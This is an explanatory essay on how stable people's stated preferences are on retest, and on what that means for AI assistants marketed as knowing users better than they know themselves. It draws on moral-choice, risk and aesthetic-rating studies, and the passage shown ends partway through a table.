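# Are people's stated preferences stable enough to guide AI models that claim to know them better than they do?

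## The claim to know a person better, and how to test it

An AI assistant can learn what a user wants from what they say or from what they do. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked to choose, rank or rate options. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what the person does outside a questionnaire, such as what they buy, read or cancel. The two can disagree. Stated preferences can also change when the same person gets the same question in March and again in April, which is a problem for an assistant that follows what users say. If an assistant supposedly sees past users' words to what they really want, it isn't obvious what would count as its being right.

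### Who makes the claim

Companies that build AI assistants now advertise how well their products will know their users. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement that SiliconANGLE (2025) covered on 30 July, Meta promised AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals". In August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, broadened the promise in Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone*, saying that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, highlighted the domestic examples, in which the agent monitors Zuckerberg's sleep, watches him train and helps him bake with his daughter.

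OpenAI says the point of ChatGPT's memory is "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". The phrase comes from *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a system that goes through past conversations in the background and compiles notes on the user. In August 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a descendant of ChatGPT could soon watch a user's screen, sit in on every meeting and have "perfect context of your whole life", according to Goel's *Within 6 months, ChatGPT could watch your screen, record calls*. *Google connects Gemini to users’ emails and photos* (Nolan, January 2026) describes Google's version, called Personal Intelligence.

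These are all claims to know the user well, but not to know the user's wants better than the user does. Two of them lean the other way, since Zuckerberg's essay favours "letting people decide what matters in their own lives" and Altman, in Goel's account, said the system would not make decisions on users' behalf. Commentators added the comparison with the user's own knowledge. The futurist Griffin (2025), in *Sam Altman says AI will soon be able to remember your whole life*, wrote that an AI with 165,000 data points on a person "will know you better than you know yourself". A reporter at Gizmodo interpreted Zuckerberg's plan as an AI that knows people deeply enough "to run your life better than you can". Blashki (2026) is more careful, titling his article *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*. He works in a clinic and had asked an assistant about a child's rash; it answered,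 then asked whether the child was a patient or a grandchild. The assistant's recall is striking, but remembering that he has grandchildren does not show that it knows what he wants.

OpenAI's own test of whether memory follows preferences is more modest than the talk around it. It checks, for example, whether the model suggests vegetarian meals to a user who has said they are vegetarian. Answers are scored against what the user said, so the best possible score is full agreement with the user, and no result could show that the model knows better than the user.

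### Four things "knows better" could mean

Anyone who claims that a model knows a person better has to specify what the model predicts and who or what it outperforms. There are at least four versions of this claim, and one can easily be true when another is false.

The least ambitious claim is that a model can predict a person's next answer to a question better than their previous answer does. Researchers can test this by comparing how often the model's prediction and the previous answer each match the new one. Any dataset in which people answer the same questions more than once allows this comparison. One such dataset exists for *digital twins*, AI models that receive data about one person and answer as that person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used records of 2,058 Americans whose last round of questions repeated 17 tasks from earlier rounds.

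The person's *self-forecast*, their own prediction of what they will later choose or enjoy, is harder to beat than a prediction that they will repeat their last choice. Suppose a woman nearly always orders fish but had steak last Friday. Assuming she will repeat Friday's order predicts steak, but she would predict fish. A model that has learned her habits would also predict fish, so it would be more accurate than the repeated order but no more accurate than she is. She may also know things that the model doesn't, such as her plan to give up fish in January. A fair test records her forecast before she chooses and withholds the model's prediction until afterwards, since hearing it might change her order.

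A model can also be tested on later satisfaction, which means predicting how a person will rate an outcome once they have lived with it. This can be a very different skill from predicting choices. If someone starts another episode at midnight every night and regrets it every morning, a model that predicted only the choice would score perfectly and might recommend the next episode. Satisfaction is harder to study than choice because nobody observes how much the person would have liked the option they turned down, unless an experimenter assigns options at random. The rating is also an answer to a question, so it has whatever instability such answers have.

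In its most ambitious form, the claim is that the model knows a person's *idealised preference*, which is what they would want under better conditions, if they were better informed, calmer or more reflective. There is no answer to check the model against until somebody specifies which conditions count as better. The model could be right even if the person never agreed with it, which makes the claim powerful but very hard to refute. Correctly predicting the person's answers next month would only weakly support the claim, because the midnight viewer's next choice is predictable whether or not a calmer version of the viewer would endorse it.

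### How much of an answer is stable

The next-answer reading is the easiest to test, but a good score on it is also the easiest to misread. A standard model from psychological measurement shows why. It represents a person's answer on one occasion as X = T + E. T is the stable part, the average of the answers the person would give if asked many times under the same conditions. E is everything that pushes this particular answer away from that average, such as a mood, a misreading, or the order of the options. The model assumes that E averages out to zero, is unrelated to T, varies by the same amount each time, and is unrelated from one occasion to the next.

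*Retest reliability*, r, is the correlation between the answers the same people give to the same questions on two occasions. Since the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, only the stable part of an answer can produce a correlation, so r equals Var(T)/Var(X), the share of the variation in answers that is stable.

Suppose an AI model predicts T exactly for everybody. The covariance of T with people's actual answers, X, is Var(T), because the error is uncorrelated with T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of sd(T)/sd(X), which is √r, the square root of the reliability. Any other prediction P that is uncorrelated with the day's error correlates with the answers at corr(P, T) × √r, so its correlation can't exceed √r.

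If a person's answers have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect measure of their preference would correlate with their next answer at 0.80. Their previous answer correlates with the next one at only 0.64, because it contains error of its own. A model that scores 0.75 therefore predicts the next answer better than the previous answer does, though not as well as a perfect measure would. But the average of four earlier answers also correlates with the next answer at about 0.75, and the average of ten at about 0.78. A model that outperforms one earlier answer may only be cancelling noise, as averaging does, so the average of several earlier answers is a fairer comparison.

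Two of the assumptions matter a lot in practice. The ceiling assumes that predictions use no information about the day's error, but an assistant that has monitored a bad night's sleep has some. It might predict this morning's irritable answer and exceed the ceiling. It would then be better at predicting what the user says because it tracks the error, which on this model isn't part of what the user stably wants.

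The other assumption is that errors are unrelated across occasions. If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent, reliability rises even though their preferences are no firmer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues took precautions against this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. To make the repeats harder to spot, they mixed them with other pairs, swapped the patients left and right, and shuffled the order of the listed features.

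### Two people with the same flip rate

A simpler measure for either-or choices is the *flip rate*, the share of repeated choices in which a person picks a different option the second time. It is harder to interpret than it looks, as an invented example shows.

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, each answer 100 either-or questions in spring and again in autumn. Each changes 18 answers.

Ana leans one way on every question and picks her favoured option with probability 0.9 each time she is asked. The chance that her answer changes between two askings is 18% (0.9 × 0.1 for switching away from her favoured option, plus 0.1 × 0.9 for switching to it). Ben always gives the same answer to 64 of the questions. On the other 36 he picks at random each time, with equal odds, so half of those answers, 18, are different in autumn.

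Suppose a model has learned every one of these leans. For Ana, it predicts the favoured option and is right 90% of the time, while her spring answers match her autumn answers 82% of the time. For Ben, it is right on the 64 settled questions and on half of the 36 coin tosses, or 82% overall, which is also how often his spring answers match his autumn ones. The model is therefore eight points more accurate than Ana's earlier answers but no more accurate than Ben's. More data and a bigger model won't improve its predictions for Ben unless his coin tosses have causes that the model can detect.

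| | Ana: every choice leans 90/10 | Ben: 64% fixed, 36% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on one retest | 18% | 18% |
| Earlier answer matches the next | 82% | 82% |
| Model with the right leans matches the next | 90% | 82% |
| Same answer in all of 3 askings | 73% | 73% |
| Same answer in all of 4 askings | 66% | 69% |
| Same answer in all of 10 askings | 35% | 64% |

*Expected values for the two invented respondents.*

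Asking each question a third time doesn't help tell Ana and Ben apart. With two options, three answers either all agree or exactly two of the three pairs among them disagree. The share of questions with any disagreement is therefore always one and a half times the flip rate, or 27% for both Ana and Ben. A small gap appears with the fourth asking. By the tenth, Ana has given the same answer every time on about a third of her questions, and Ben on nearly two thirds of his.

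The choice of score matters too. If each option is the favoured one equally often, a flip rate of 18% corresponds to a retest correlation of 0.64 across the questions, the same figure as above, and the ceiling is 0.80 for both people. A model can reach that ceiling for Ben by giving graded predictions, confident on the 64 settled questions and fifty-fifty on the rest. It then beats his earlier answers on correlation, 0.80 to 0.64, but only ties with them on hits, at 82 each. The only thing it has learned about Ben beyond his spring answers is which questions he has no view on. That's worth knowing, but the headline "AI predicts Ben better than Ben does" would be misleading.

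Real people are presumably somewhere between the two. Boerstler and colleagues report a related measure, which readers could easily mistake for one minus the flip rate: the share of a person's answers that match that person's own most frequent choice. For the three contested pairs of patients in their second study, the averages were between 86% and 88%. An average of 86% is compatible with a flip rate of 24%, if everyone picks their usual choice 86% of the time, and with one as low as 14%, if 72% of people never waver and the rest choose at random. The measure also overstates the consistency of people who choose at random. Unless their answers tie exactly, one option comes out ahead by luck, so someone who chooses at random ten times scores 62% on average.

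From the ten sessions, unlike a single retest, we can infer that some people's preferences on the contested pairs were close to settled while others chose almost at random. Participants ranged from 50% to 100% on these pairs. Someone with a true 86/14 lean would almost never split evenly over that many askings, so a single lean shared by everyone, the group version of Ana, does not fit.

### Error, change and absence

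So far "error" has covered any instability in people's answers, but the claim to know a person better depends on why their answers change. When someone gives a different answer the second time, there are at least three possible explanations. They may have a preference that one of the answers failed to reflect, which is random error. They may have changed their mind, in which case both answers were correct when they gave them. Or they may have no preference on the matter and have made up an answer because someone asked.

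In the first case, a model can be a better guide to the person's preference than a single answer. In the second, a model with years of data on the old preference will make confident but outdated predictions, and the person's latest answer is the better guide. In the third, there is no settled preference to know. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who prioritizes equity when allocating medical resources one day and efficiency the next, though nothing relevant has changed. They say we would not know which policy, "if either", the doctor really prefers.

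The timing of flips can help separate some of these causes. Random error produces about as many flips over an hour as over a month. A change of mind produces more flips the longer the gap, and the new answer then lasts, as in A, A, A, B, B, B rather than A, B, A, A, B, A. Moods produce answers that agree within a session but differ across sessions, without a lasting change to a new answer. In the second kidney study, participants answered each repeated pair twice in every session, as this comparison requires.

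The kidney studies also have some evidence on the kind of error involved. Slips of the finger were probably a small part of it, because participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't look like the explanation either, since on the contested pairs people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, scored the two patients accordingly, and found that people chose more consistently when the scores were further apart. Some of that association is built in, because the weights were estimated partly from the repeated choices. Nor does it separate error from the lack of a preference. If two patients score almost the same by a person's own weights, the person may have a weak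 preference that noise often overrides, or no preference between them.

Their evidence that people change how they decide from session to session is weaker than it first appears. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models fitted to the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for a simulated chooser following one fixed rule. They take this gap as evidence of change, but the simulated chooser never made a mistake. A person who followed one fixed rule with some random error would also produce session models that disagree, because each model would fit the random errors in its own session. The comparison needs a simulated chooser that errs about as often as people do.

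An assistant with a memory runs into the same problem with much less data. OpenAI designed its system to update outdated notes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes a past trip once July is over. That update requires only the date, but there is no comparable way to decide what to do when a user who once said they were vegetarian asks for a steak recipe. They may have changed their diet, may never have followed it very strictly, or may be cooking for a guest, and a single request isn't enough to tell which.

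## Asking the same people again about choices, values and moral questions

Boerstler and colleagues asked a small number of people the same kidney questions many times. They recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested. Six pairs of patients recurred in every session. In the second study, on the three pairs meant to be obvious, more than 99% of all choices went to the same patient, and people stuck to their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. The abstract gives 10% to 18% across both studies, but the averages in the paper's tables run only from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

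Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and each had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs, chosen to vary in difficulty, came back twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest the features split four against four.

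According to the abstract, participants changed their response to the same pair "around 6-20% of the time". This is again the share of answers that depart from a person's most frequent choice, not the flip rate. (One sentence in the methods section reverses the definition, but the formula is clear.) The flip rate would be between 20% and 32% on the hardest pairs and between 6% and 11% on the easiest, depending on whether a few people choose at random or everyone wavers a little. The figures also pool repeats from the same 22-minute session with repeats from different days, so they don't purely measure change over time.

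### Close calls

Both teams scored the patients with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. Under this model, a participant picks the higher-scoring patient with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the gap between the two patients' scores. So even if a participant's weights never change, the probability that they answer differently the second time is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when the patients' scores tie, 39% when the gap is 1, 21% when it is 2 and 9% when it is 3.

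Keswani and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, with consistency falling by about four percentage points for each point the gap shrank. They estimated each person's weights from pairs that weren't repeated, which avoids the circularity in Boerstler and colleagues' version but leaves a different problem. Someone who answers at random will be inconsistent and will also get fitted weights close to zero, which makes every pair look like a close call for that person. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Both teams found the association, and neither method has the other's main flaw, so the association is probably real.

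Keswani and colleagues take the link between difficulty and instability as evidence that instability isn't just random noise. But random noise around a fixed preference would produce the same link, because a small disturbance can only overturn a close decision. We can still use the link to predict where instability will be worst. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are also the most informative answers for learning how a person trades one feature against another, so a model has to rely most on the noisiest answers.

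People who took more features into account were less consistent too. Keswani and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if a person's choices depend on one feature and about 2.1 if they depend equally on all eight. In their regression, consistency drops by about eight points when the number of equally important features doubles. Noise may again explain part of this, since random answers also spread the fitted importance over many features. Choices can be stable even when the patients differ in many ways. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' obvious pairs, the patients differed on all five features and people were 99% consistent.

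### Whether people change how they decide

Fixed weights plus noise would explain much of this. To see whether the weights themselves moved, both teams compared models fitted to separate sessions.

In Boerstler and colleagues' study, models fitted to different sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, against 73.4% for models of two different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the researchers fitted the same-person models to at most 60 answers each, but fitted the models for comparing different people to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models fitted to more data are less noisy and so agree more often. If the researchers had used one session per person throughout, the 73.4% would probably have been lower.

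The larger study has better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, their score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This score declined as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation is weak (−0.12). Random error can't explain the decline, because it would lower agreement equally at every gap. But the correlation pools people who completed different numbers of sessions, and those who completed more supplied more of the long gaps.

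Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on both consistency on the repeated pairs and agreement between session models. The 147 people who were steady on both started with few features and relied more and more on the one that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unsteady on both used the most features throughout, and the importance of those features shifted the most. Keswani and colleagues report that this shift grew strongly from session to session (r = 0.74), but their measure is cumulative, so it can only rise.

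The people who simplified may have been tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they think when they consider everything. Or they may have been working out their view as they went along, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Psychologists call a preference formed this way, rather than retrieved from memory, a *constructed preference*. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone aren't enough to tell whether people were tired or working out their view, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

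But people don't always describe their own choices accurately. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The steadiest choosers' scores were furthest from the importance estimated from their choices, apparently because they listed features they had hardly used. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them. So this is weak evidence that people can choose consistently without knowing which features influence them.

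### Training a model on people who waver

Keswani and colleagues also trained three AI models to predict the answers. Two were small neural networks fitted to one person at a time. The third was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on half of everyone's pooled answers. A personal network that scored the two patients had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For GPT-2 the difference was five points, but GPT-2 did worse than the personal networks for every group.

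Some of the extra error was unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's preferences can't predict their random departures from them. A rise in errors over time is more informative. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training, and the increase was significant for three of the four possible training sessions. Their regressions imply that a tenfold increase in that number added between one and five percentage points to this group's error rate, depending on the training session. The effect is modest, but most people completed the whole study in less than two weeks.

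Designers of the assistant face a dilemma. Averaging a person's old answers reduces noise but misses changes of mind, and the people whose models went out of date also gave the noisiest answers.

### Dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave participants six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. In one, a man on a pier can make loud noises that will divert a shark from five swimmers to a single swimmer closer by. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". The study analysed answers from 288 people who responded twice, six to eight days apart, including 241 who responded a third time after another week.

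The average retest reliability for a single dilemma was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill one patient for their organs to 20% for a bystander who could redirect poisonous gas. People who crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, on a scale whose ends are six points apart. However, 46% of participants never crossed on any of the six dilemmas.

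People who change their minds for good reasons don't have defective preferences, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of such changes. They asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. About 16% said yes, and they accounted for 19% of the crossings between the first two rounds, barely more than their share. Scores on questionnaires about open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking predicted little or nothing.

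They also argue that the changes mostly didn't last, because people who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds were more likely than others to cross it between the second and the third, with an odds ratio of 4.9. But since 14% crossed the first time and 12% the second, that odds ratio implies that only about a third of those who had crossed went back.

If the changes were pure noise, about half of the people who switched would have switched back, rather than one third. Suppose a person answers "should" with probability p and "should not" with probability q = 1 − p, independently each time. The first two answers differ with probability 2pq. The person switches and then switches back with probability p²q + q²p = pq, which is half of 2pq. This is true for any p, so half of those who switch would switch back, or slightly less than half once we allow for answers at the midpoint.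 One third is a rough estimate, but it suggests that some of the changes lasted at least another week. The evidence against changes of mind is therefore weaker than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say.

General statements of moral values don't seem much steadier than judgments about specific cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with short statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One team found reliabilities between 0.68 and 0.82 for the five scores, and another found 0.46 to 0.75. Reliability depends on who answers and the time between tests, as well as on the questions, which may explain the gap between the two teams' results.

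### Why self-descriptions are steadier than choices

Economists and psychologists have retested attitudes to risk far more often than moral judgements. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures included self-descriptions, tasks such as choosing between lotteries, usually for real money, and reports of risky activities such as smoking. The average correlation was 0.20 between self-descriptions, 0.08 between task scores, and 0.06 between self-descriptions and task scores.

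Frey and colleagues also calculated a general factor, a statistical summary of what the measures have in common, and retested 109 people six months later. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, a later paper on the same project, gives the factor's retest reliability as 0.85, higher than for any behavioural task.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast on a much larger scale in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents and used a model that separates random error from gradual change over the years.

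| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Range across areas of life | Ceiling on prediction (√ of reliability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) | 0.78 |
| Reported frequency | Alcoholic drinks in the last seven days | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) | 0.77 |
| Behavioural task | Share of risky choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) | 0.50 |

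*Reliabilities from Bagaïni and colleagues; the last column applies the square-root rule for predictions that use no information about the day's error.*

Averaging explains the steadiness of the general factor. If k measures all correlate at r with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Frey and colleagues had 22 self-description scores with an average correlation of 0.20, so the reliability of their average is 0.85. Questions that are individually quite noisy can therefore produce a steady overall picture of a person.

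Averaging over questions can't explain the pattern in the table, though, because most of the self-descriptions there consist of a single question, while most of the tasks involve many choices. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people already average when they describe themselves, by drawing on memories of many occasions. A lottery task averages only the choices a person makes in one session.

They also suggest that a tightly structured task may push everyone towards the same behaviour. This would lower reliability even if nobody became less consistent, because it would shrink the stable differences between people. If the error variance is 1, for example, reliability falls from 0.60 to 0.25 when the variance of those stable differences falls from 1.5 to a third. In the obvious kidney pairs, an extreme case, almost everyone chose the same patient every time, so there was hardly any variation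 between people for a retest correlation to pick up. A reliability of 0.25 therefore shows that one round of the task is a poor way to tell people apart, but not that they keep changing their answers.

Self-descriptions may instead be stable because people repeat "I'm a careful person" as part of how they see themselves, whether or not they act carefully. Frey and colleagues' data count against the strongest version of this explanation, since self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.13 with reported risky activities, compared with 0.03 for the tasks. But both correlations are small, and people reported the activities themselves, which may have raised the correlation for self-descriptions.

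The different measures seem to capture largely different things, since noise alone cannot explain why they disagree. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 could correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, if they captured the same trait. Bagaïni and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Correctly learning that a user "likes taking risks" would therefore do little to help an assistant predict which lottery the user would choose.

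Survey answers also held up better than experimental tasks over a longer period, at least in one setting. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Survey answers about social preferences (how people treat and regard others) were quite stable. Experimental measures of risk taking, patience and social preferences were not, and for risk aversion the correlations over time were close to zero. People's circumstances can change a lot in ten years, but the survey answers were stable over the same period.

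Other retests of choice tasks have shown greater stability. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and "remarkably stable" individual characteristics for two tasks that measure patience and attitudes to risk. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, also found very high stability over three rounds between 2013 and 2015, but only in the aggregate. This is a much weaker claim, because aggregate results can stay the same while individuals change their answers. In the most evenly split kidney pair, for example, 53% of answers favoured one patient, and that figure would stay the same however many people switched, as long as equal numbers switched in each direction.

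### Memory, carelessness and who comes back

If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, all these retests make them look steadier than they are, and the bias could be substantial. For example, if 30% of the second answers to the dilemmas were copied from memory and the rest were fresh judgements, the 14% that crossed the midpoint would be 20% of the fresh judgements.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas less recognisable, but a distinctive story, such as one about a shark, is still easy to remember. The correlations rose in all six dilemmas, from an average of 0.66 over the first interval to 0.74 over the second. Memory could have caused the rise, as could views becoming more settled with practice or less careful participants dropping out before the third round.

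Memory is less likely to explain consistent answers in the kidney studies, because the repeated pairs were shuffled lists of numbers and most of the other pairs were new in every session. For Keswani and colleagues' steadiest group, a network trained on one session predicted around 85% of the answers in later sessions. Most of those answers were about pairs the person had never seen, so remembering individual answers can't account for that consistency.

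The opposite complaint is that retests make people look less steady than they are, because participants in online surveys don't pay attention. Boerstler and colleagues' obvious pairs offer a way to check. Someone who answers without reading will pick the wrong patient half the time, on both obvious and contested pairs. People departed from their usual choice on at most 1% of answers to the obvious pairs, so no more than about 2% of answers can have been random. Random answers would therefore account for at most one point of the 12% to 14% of answers that departed from people's usual choice on the contested pairs.

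People might also have read only the top line of the list. In one of the obvious pairs, just one of the five features favoured the patient people rarely chose, so this shortcut would have led them to choose that patient a fifth of the time. Such choices made up 1% of answers, so people can have used the shortcut no more than about 5% of the time. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more consistent, averaging 92% compared with 93% for all the repeated pairs.

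Carelessness may have mattered more in the larger study. The 6% departure rate on its easiest pairs would allow up to 12% of answers to be random, which could account for up to six of the 20 points on the hardest pairs. These figures are upper limits because even the easiest pairs involved a real trade-off. In one, the patient who was worse off on seven features stood to gain five more years of life, so some people may have been torn. But people who were unsteady on both measures also answered faster than those whose answers wavered while their session models stayed steady, which is another sign of haste.

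All these studies also lost many of their participants. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong finished with 241 of the 461 they had recruited. People who return for every session and pass every check are probably more careful than average, so the general public may be less consistent than these figures suggest. However, none of the participants had anything at stake in their answers. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that people's judgements could be steadier in real life than in an online survey.

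Participants can also remember a general rule rather than their specific answers. Someone who decided in the first session to favour whoever would gain the most years of life might apply the same rule in the fifth without recalling a single pair. The remembered rule contaminates the result if the aim is to find out what participants thought before anyone asked, but it may be the most useful thing to know for predicting what they will say next or acting on a policy they have thought about and adopted.

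## Asking the same people again about art, faces, voices and films

People often like one painting or singing voice more than another without knowing why, so they have more trouble settling on a rule for judging art or voices than for choosing between kidney patients. Retests of taste therefore give an idea of how steady people's preferences are when they have little to go on except their enjoyment.

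### Shared taste, private taste and error

If two people rate the same painting differently, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have been tired. Researchers separate these possibilities by dividing the variation in ratings into three parts. *Shared taste* is the part that comes from some items being more popular than others. *Private taste* is the part that comes from a person consistently liking a particular item more or less than other people do. The rest is error. An AI model can learn shared taste from anyone's ratings, but it needs data about the individual to learn private taste.

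When each person rates each item only once, researchers can't tell private taste from error, because both make a person's ratings differ from the average. A second round of ratings separates the two, because only private taste recurs.

In each of three invented groups, ratings of some faces have a variance of 8, of which shared taste contributes 3. Two different people have only shared taste in common, so their ratings correlate at 3/8, or 0.38, in every group. Two ratings by the same person also have private taste in common, so their correlation depends on how much of the other 5 is private taste.

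| Group | Shared | Private | Error | Correlation between two people | Correlation between one person's two ratings | Private share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private taste | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Some of each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 50% |
| No error | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 63% |

*Variances and correlations for three invented groups.*

A researcher with a single round of ratings would see the same 0.38 in all three groups. The last column is the "beholder index" from *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006), which is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste. A second version of the index also counts how generously a person rates overall as private taste. It isn't obvious which version is better, because someone who rates everything two points lower than other people may enjoy everything less or may just use the scale differently.

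Hönekopp disputed the claim that people largely share the same standards of facial attractiveness. The usual evidence for it was a high Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of a group's average rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, alpha rises with the number of raters, so it can be high even if they barely agree. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) repeats his example of 80 people whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 but have an alpha of 0.90. Hönekopp's own results were close to the middle row of the table. In his first experiment the index was 0.49, and students' ratings correlated at 0.74 with their own ratings a week later.

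### Faces and voices

Kramer and colleagues asked 60 students to rate 200 photographs of celebrities, half of whom were famous only in their own countries and so unfamiliar to the students. Each student rated the photographs for one trait, such as attractiveness or dominance, and then unexpectedly had to rate them all again in the same sitting. When students rated the dominance of unfamiliar faces, each student's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, while different students' ratings correlated at 0.37. By the same reasoning as for the invented groups, about 37% of the variation was shared taste, 25% private taste and 38% error.

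Private taste would then be 40% of stable taste (0.25/0.62), but Kramer and colleagues' index puts it at 55%. The difference probably comes from how people used the scale. If two students rank the faces identically but one uses the whole scale and the other only the middle, their ratings correlate perfectly, yet the index counts some of the difference between them as private taste. Kramer and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of shared taste, 14%, by squaring the 0.37. This is too low, because the share of variation that comes from shared taste is the correlation itself. Its square is the share of variation in one student's ratings that another student's ratings can predict.

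The study had only ten students per trait, so it can separate extremes but not similar traits. Private taste made up 82% of stable taste when students judged how much an unfamiliar face resembled their own mother or father, and 21% when they judged how masculine or feminine it looked, roughly as one would expect. But the order of dominance and trustworthiness depended on the photographs: private taste made up 55% for dominance and 41% for trustworthiness with unfamiliar faces, but 44% and 55% with familiar ones.

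Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, used more people and a longer gap between ratings. In Frankfurt, 62 listeners aged 22 to 85 rated how much they liked each of 330 recordings on a scale from 1 to 9, then did so again up to 14 days later. In the recordings, 22 trained Brazilian singers sang each of three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke the words as if to an adult and as if to a baby.

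The correlation between a listener's two sets of ratings averaged 0.49 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.78. Private taste made up 59% of stable taste for speech to babies, 61% for lullabies and opera, 74% for pop and 75% for speech to adults. Listeners seem to have agreed more about speech to babies because they shared a dislike of it. These percentages exclude error, which made up about half of the variation. By the square-root rule, even a perfect measure of a typical listener's taste would correlate with that listener's next ratings at only about 0.70. A model could have learned little about the taste of listeners whose two sets of ratings hardly correlated.

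The 0.49 may even be slightly too high, because it pools all five styles. A listener who reliably dislikes opera looks consistent even if they rank the opera singers differently the second time.

| What people judged | People | Gap | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of unfamiliar faces (Kramer and colleagues) | 10 students | Same sitting | 0.78 |
| Attractiveness of faces (Hönekopp) | Students | One week | 0.74 |
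| Dominance of unfamiliar faces (Kramer and colleagues) | 10 students | Same sitting | 0.62 |
| Liking of voices (Bruder and colleagues) | 62 adults | Up to 14 days | 0.49 |

The gap between faces and voices in the table may come from the items people judged rather than from how well they know their own minds. The celebrities ranged from about 20 to 70 years old, while the singers were all trained women performing the same three melodies. When items are alike, more of the choices between them are close, and the kidney studies found that people waver most on close choices. A fair comparison would need faces and voices that differed equally in appeal, which would be hard to arrange.

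### Rankings at different ages

Contrary to a common assumption, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, found that young adults' preferences tended to be more stable than those of children and old people. They had 76 people aged 3 to 99 arrange printed pictures from least to most favourite and do it again two weeks later. There were four sets of eight pictures: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters.

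Pugach and colleagues' stability index is 4 minus the average number of places that a picture moved between the two rankings, so identical rankings score 4. If someone ranks n pictures at random both times, the average move is (n² − 1)/(3n), which is 2.625 for eight pictures. Random rankings should therefore score about 1.375, and their simulation gave 1.37.

| Age group | People | Stability index | Average move (places) | Position between random (0%) and identical (100%) |
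|---|---|---|---|---|
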